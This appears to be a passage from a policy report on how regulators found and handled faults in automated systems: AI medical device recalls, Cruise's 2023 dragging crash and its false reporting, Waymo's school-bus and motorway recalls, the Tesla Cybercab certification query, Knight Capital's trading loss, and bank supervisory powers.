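Even a strong link might not be causal. Makers recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with hardware, against 2.1% of software sold alone. Testing the AI on patients does not prevent a scanner from overheating, and Lee and colleagues did not adjust for whether a product included hardware. Neither study knew how often clinics used each device, and faults are more likely to be found in widely used products. This may also explain why publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls, although Lee and colleagues suspect that investors push such companies to launch too early. Both studies also relied on the FDA's public documents, which can omit tests.

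Testing on patients could plausibly have caught some of the diagnostic errors before sale. Lee and colleagues suggest that clearances should lapse unless the maker supplies confirming data. American device law would then set a date by which a maker must supply the data or stop selling, even if nobody has proved a fault.

The studies do not record who discovered each fault. But for 22 of the 43 recalled devices, Ren and colleagues found neither a report in the FDA's adverse-event database nor a safety notice in any of 18 European countries, so the makers probably found many of those faults through their own tests or customers' complaints.

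### Cruise, 2023

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco under California permits. In August 2023, the state's DMV had the company halve its fleet there after one of its cars collided with a fire engine.

On October 2, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the impact as a side collision, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, trapped underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

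Cruise's staff met regulators the next day. The DMV said the staff showed a video that ended when the car first stopped, while Cruise said it had played the whole recording. A law firm hired by Cruise later concluded that staff had tried to play the full video but a poor internet connection had interfered, and that nobody from the company had mentioned the dragging aloud. The DMV heard about the dragging from another government agency and obtained the full recording on October 13.

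On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits immediately, with no end date. It said the cars were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then halted driverless service in other states too, and in November it recalled 950 vehicles to change how they behave after a crash.

The federal penalties came a year later. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million because its crash reports had left out the dragging. In November it admitted to the Justice Department that it had filed a false report, and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. Both penalties were for the reporting rather than the driving, and both were tiny for a business that had cost General Motors billions. Losing the permits harmed Cruise far more because it ended the service at once. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December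 2024, citing the cost of expansion and growing competition.

The crash revealed the driving fault, and contact between two agencies revealed the omission. The DMV used its discretion at each step. It had no published number of crashes that required a suspension, and in August it had chosen a smaller fleet instead of a suspension.

### Waymo's recalls

A software update caused the fault behind Waymo's school-bus recall. According to the company's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the August 2025 update changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. An older feature discouraged the cars from blocking buses. Together, the two sometimes caused the software to treat a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and the car drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing.

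| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 22, 2025 | Waymo's field monitoring picks up what proves to be the first known case |
| October 17 | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| October 30 | A Waymo committee approves a fix outside the normal release schedule |
| November 5–17 | Waymo installs the fix in all 3,067 affected vehicles |
| December 2 | Waymo's Safety Board decides to conduct a recall |
| January 12, 2026 | A Waymo car passes a stopped school bus in Austin, Texas |
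| November 9, 2026 | NHTSA opens an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate |

Waymo's own monitoring worked reasonably quickly, but NHTSA depended on journalists. The notice that opened its investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), lists "Media Reports" as the prompt. The agency reasoned that a fleet driving two million miles a week had probably driven around a stopped school bus before.

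Every affected car already had the new software two weeks before Waymo decided on the recall, so the recall changed nothing on the road. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) describes an earlier recall, in May 2025, of 1,212 driving systems whose software Waymo had replaced the previous November. Such a recall is mainly a public record of a fault, though it also gives NHTSA a stated remedy to check.

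The school-bus remedy did not solve the problem. In a letter in NHTSA's files, the Austin school district counted 19 violations, five of them after Waymo wrote on November 5 that updates were in place. Some of those five may have involved cars still waiting for the fix. That cannot explain the January case, described in the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car stopped correctly and prompted a remote worker to say whether it was facing a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove on. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, so ordinary drivers are a poor standard for judging the car's behaviour. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents under review happened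 after Waymo said it had completed the fix.

A state permit restriction stopped Waymo's cars from entering motorway construction zones sooner than a federal recall did. Waymo had already issued a recall over such incidents, as CBS News reports in *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. The incidents continued, and on November 11, 2026, the DMV barred the cars from California's motorways. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that three Waymo cars had entered an active closure on Highway 101, and that a driver had filmed another trying to pass police officers who were slowing traffic.

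The DMV let the rest of Waymo's service continue. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, notes that the company then also stopped driving on motorways in its other markets, where the order did not apply. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the restriction lasts until Waymo corrects the problems. There is no published measure of when it has done so, such as a number of closures that the cars must handle without error.

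Eight days after the ban, Waymo filed two more recalls, which cover all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the company was still working on a remedy for one of them, which concerned closed motorway lanes. Without the ban and Waymo's own pause, the cars could have stayed on motorways with a known, uncorrected defect. The other recall followed a collision and concerned police hand signals at junctions.

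Other investigations of Waymo also began with events on the road rather than planned audits. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) started from a crash report required by the agency's standing order. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) traces a recall to an empty car that encountered a flooded road in April.

### Tesla's Cybercab

The investigation of the Cybercab, Tesla's robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals, is closer to an audit because it began before anyone had reported a crash or defect. On September 3, 2026, Tesla put a small number of Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin and told NHTSA that they met every applicable federal standard. The agency opened an "audit query" the same day. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the query covers about 1,000 vehicles and examines the process and technical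 data behind Tesla's certification.

The dispute is over the word "applicable". NHTSA wants to know how far Tesla relied on its judgement that some standards do not apply to a car without manual controls. Zoox, by contrast, eventually applied for an exemption (Stan, 2026, *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*). If Tesla is right, Zoox may have waited eleven months for an exemption it did not need. The existing standards remain in force until NHTSA finishes rewriting them (Xinhua, 2026, *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification*).

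Opening the query did not take any Cybercab off the road. If NHTSA finds that the cars break a standard, it can require a recall and seek penalties. The current maximum is $27,874 per violation, so one violation for each of 1,000 cars could cost Tesla about $28 million. But the query concerns equipment and paperwork, so Tesla could resolve it in its favour without showing that the software drives well.

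### Knight Capital and the kill switch

Trading firms have stopping rules that take effect without a regulator's involvement. The standard example of why firms need these rules is Knight Capital, a large American stock broker that lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on August 1, 2012. Ordinary order-routing software caused the loss, not AI, but the same controls apply to any program that sends orders to a market.

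Knight had installed new code on seven of its eight servers. The eighth still held a function that the firm had stopped using years before, and the new code reused the setting that switched that function on. The function no longer registered when it had filled a customer's order, so it kept sending more orders. Knight's system made over four million trades from 212 customer orders. It built up unwanted holdings of about $3.5 billion in some stocks and bets of about $3.15 billion against others.

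Knight's system sent staff 97 emails about an error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed these as alerts and nobody acted on them. During the crisis, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old function there too.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, already required brokers to have pre-trade limits, which are automatic checks that block an order if it would exceed a preset threshold or looks like a mistake. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the positions built up, but had not connected it to anything that could block orders. The positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so a working limit would have stopped the trading almost at once.

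In October 2013 Knight agreed to pay the SEC $12 million, less than 3% of what it had already lost, and to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. It was the SEC's first case under the rule. The loss had exposed the fault. The rule also required an annual review of the controls, but the SEC found Knight's review inadequate.

The EU has since also required firms to have a kill switch, which cancels all of a firm's outstanding orders at once. A pre-trade limit can only block orders that haven't yet reached the market. Neither can undo a completed trade. In both jurisdictions, firms choose most of their own limits, so a careless firm can set them too high, but the software then enforces them automatically.

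Such rules are harder to write for medicine and driving. A broker knows at every moment, to the dollar, how much it has at risk, but a hospital may learn only days later that its alarm missed a case of sepsis. Stopping can also be dangerous. The Cruise car caused much of the harm during a manoeuvre meant to bring it to a safe stop.

### What bank examiners can still do

There is no comparable way to switch off a bank's credit model. The April 2026 guidance is unenforceable, but federal supervisors still have statutory powers. They can privately tell a bank's management to fix a problem (a "matter requiring attention"). If that fails, they can fine the bank, remove the managers responsible, or order the bank to stop a practice. A formal order generally requires a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice.

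Regulators can use these powers against weak controls as well as losses. In October 2020 the OCC fined Citibank $400 million for long-standing failures in risk management and data governance, and required the bank to seek its approval before making significant acquisitions. In 2024 it fined the bank another $75 million for making too little progress. These failures appear to have been found through ordinary supervision, rather than by a journalist or after a single accident. But the first fine came only after years of poor controls, and no fixed rule determined when the OCC would impose it.

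A faulty credit model would be a harder case. In October 2025 the OCC and FDIC proposed a narrower definition of unsafe practice, centred on material harm to a bank's finances. The $1.2 million that the hypothetical bank lost by underestimating defaults would fall far short of material harm for an institution with $80 billion in assets, however poorly the model was validated. Harm to applicants falls under other laws, and Massachusetts, rather than a bank supervisor, obtained the Earnest settlement.

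The agencies justify the higher threshold by saying that examiners had spent too much time on procedures and paperwork and too little on risks that could make a bank fail. According to Law360, the policies that the Senate Banking Committee's senior Democrat wants scrapped raise the threshold both for issuing criticism and for escalating it. The threshold for issuing it matters most for models, because an early private warning does a bank little harm and can lead to a repair before losses grow. Without the policies, an examiner could criticise the default forecasts while the error was still small. The guidance would still not be binding, so a bank that disagreed could keep using the model until supervisors had grounds for an order.
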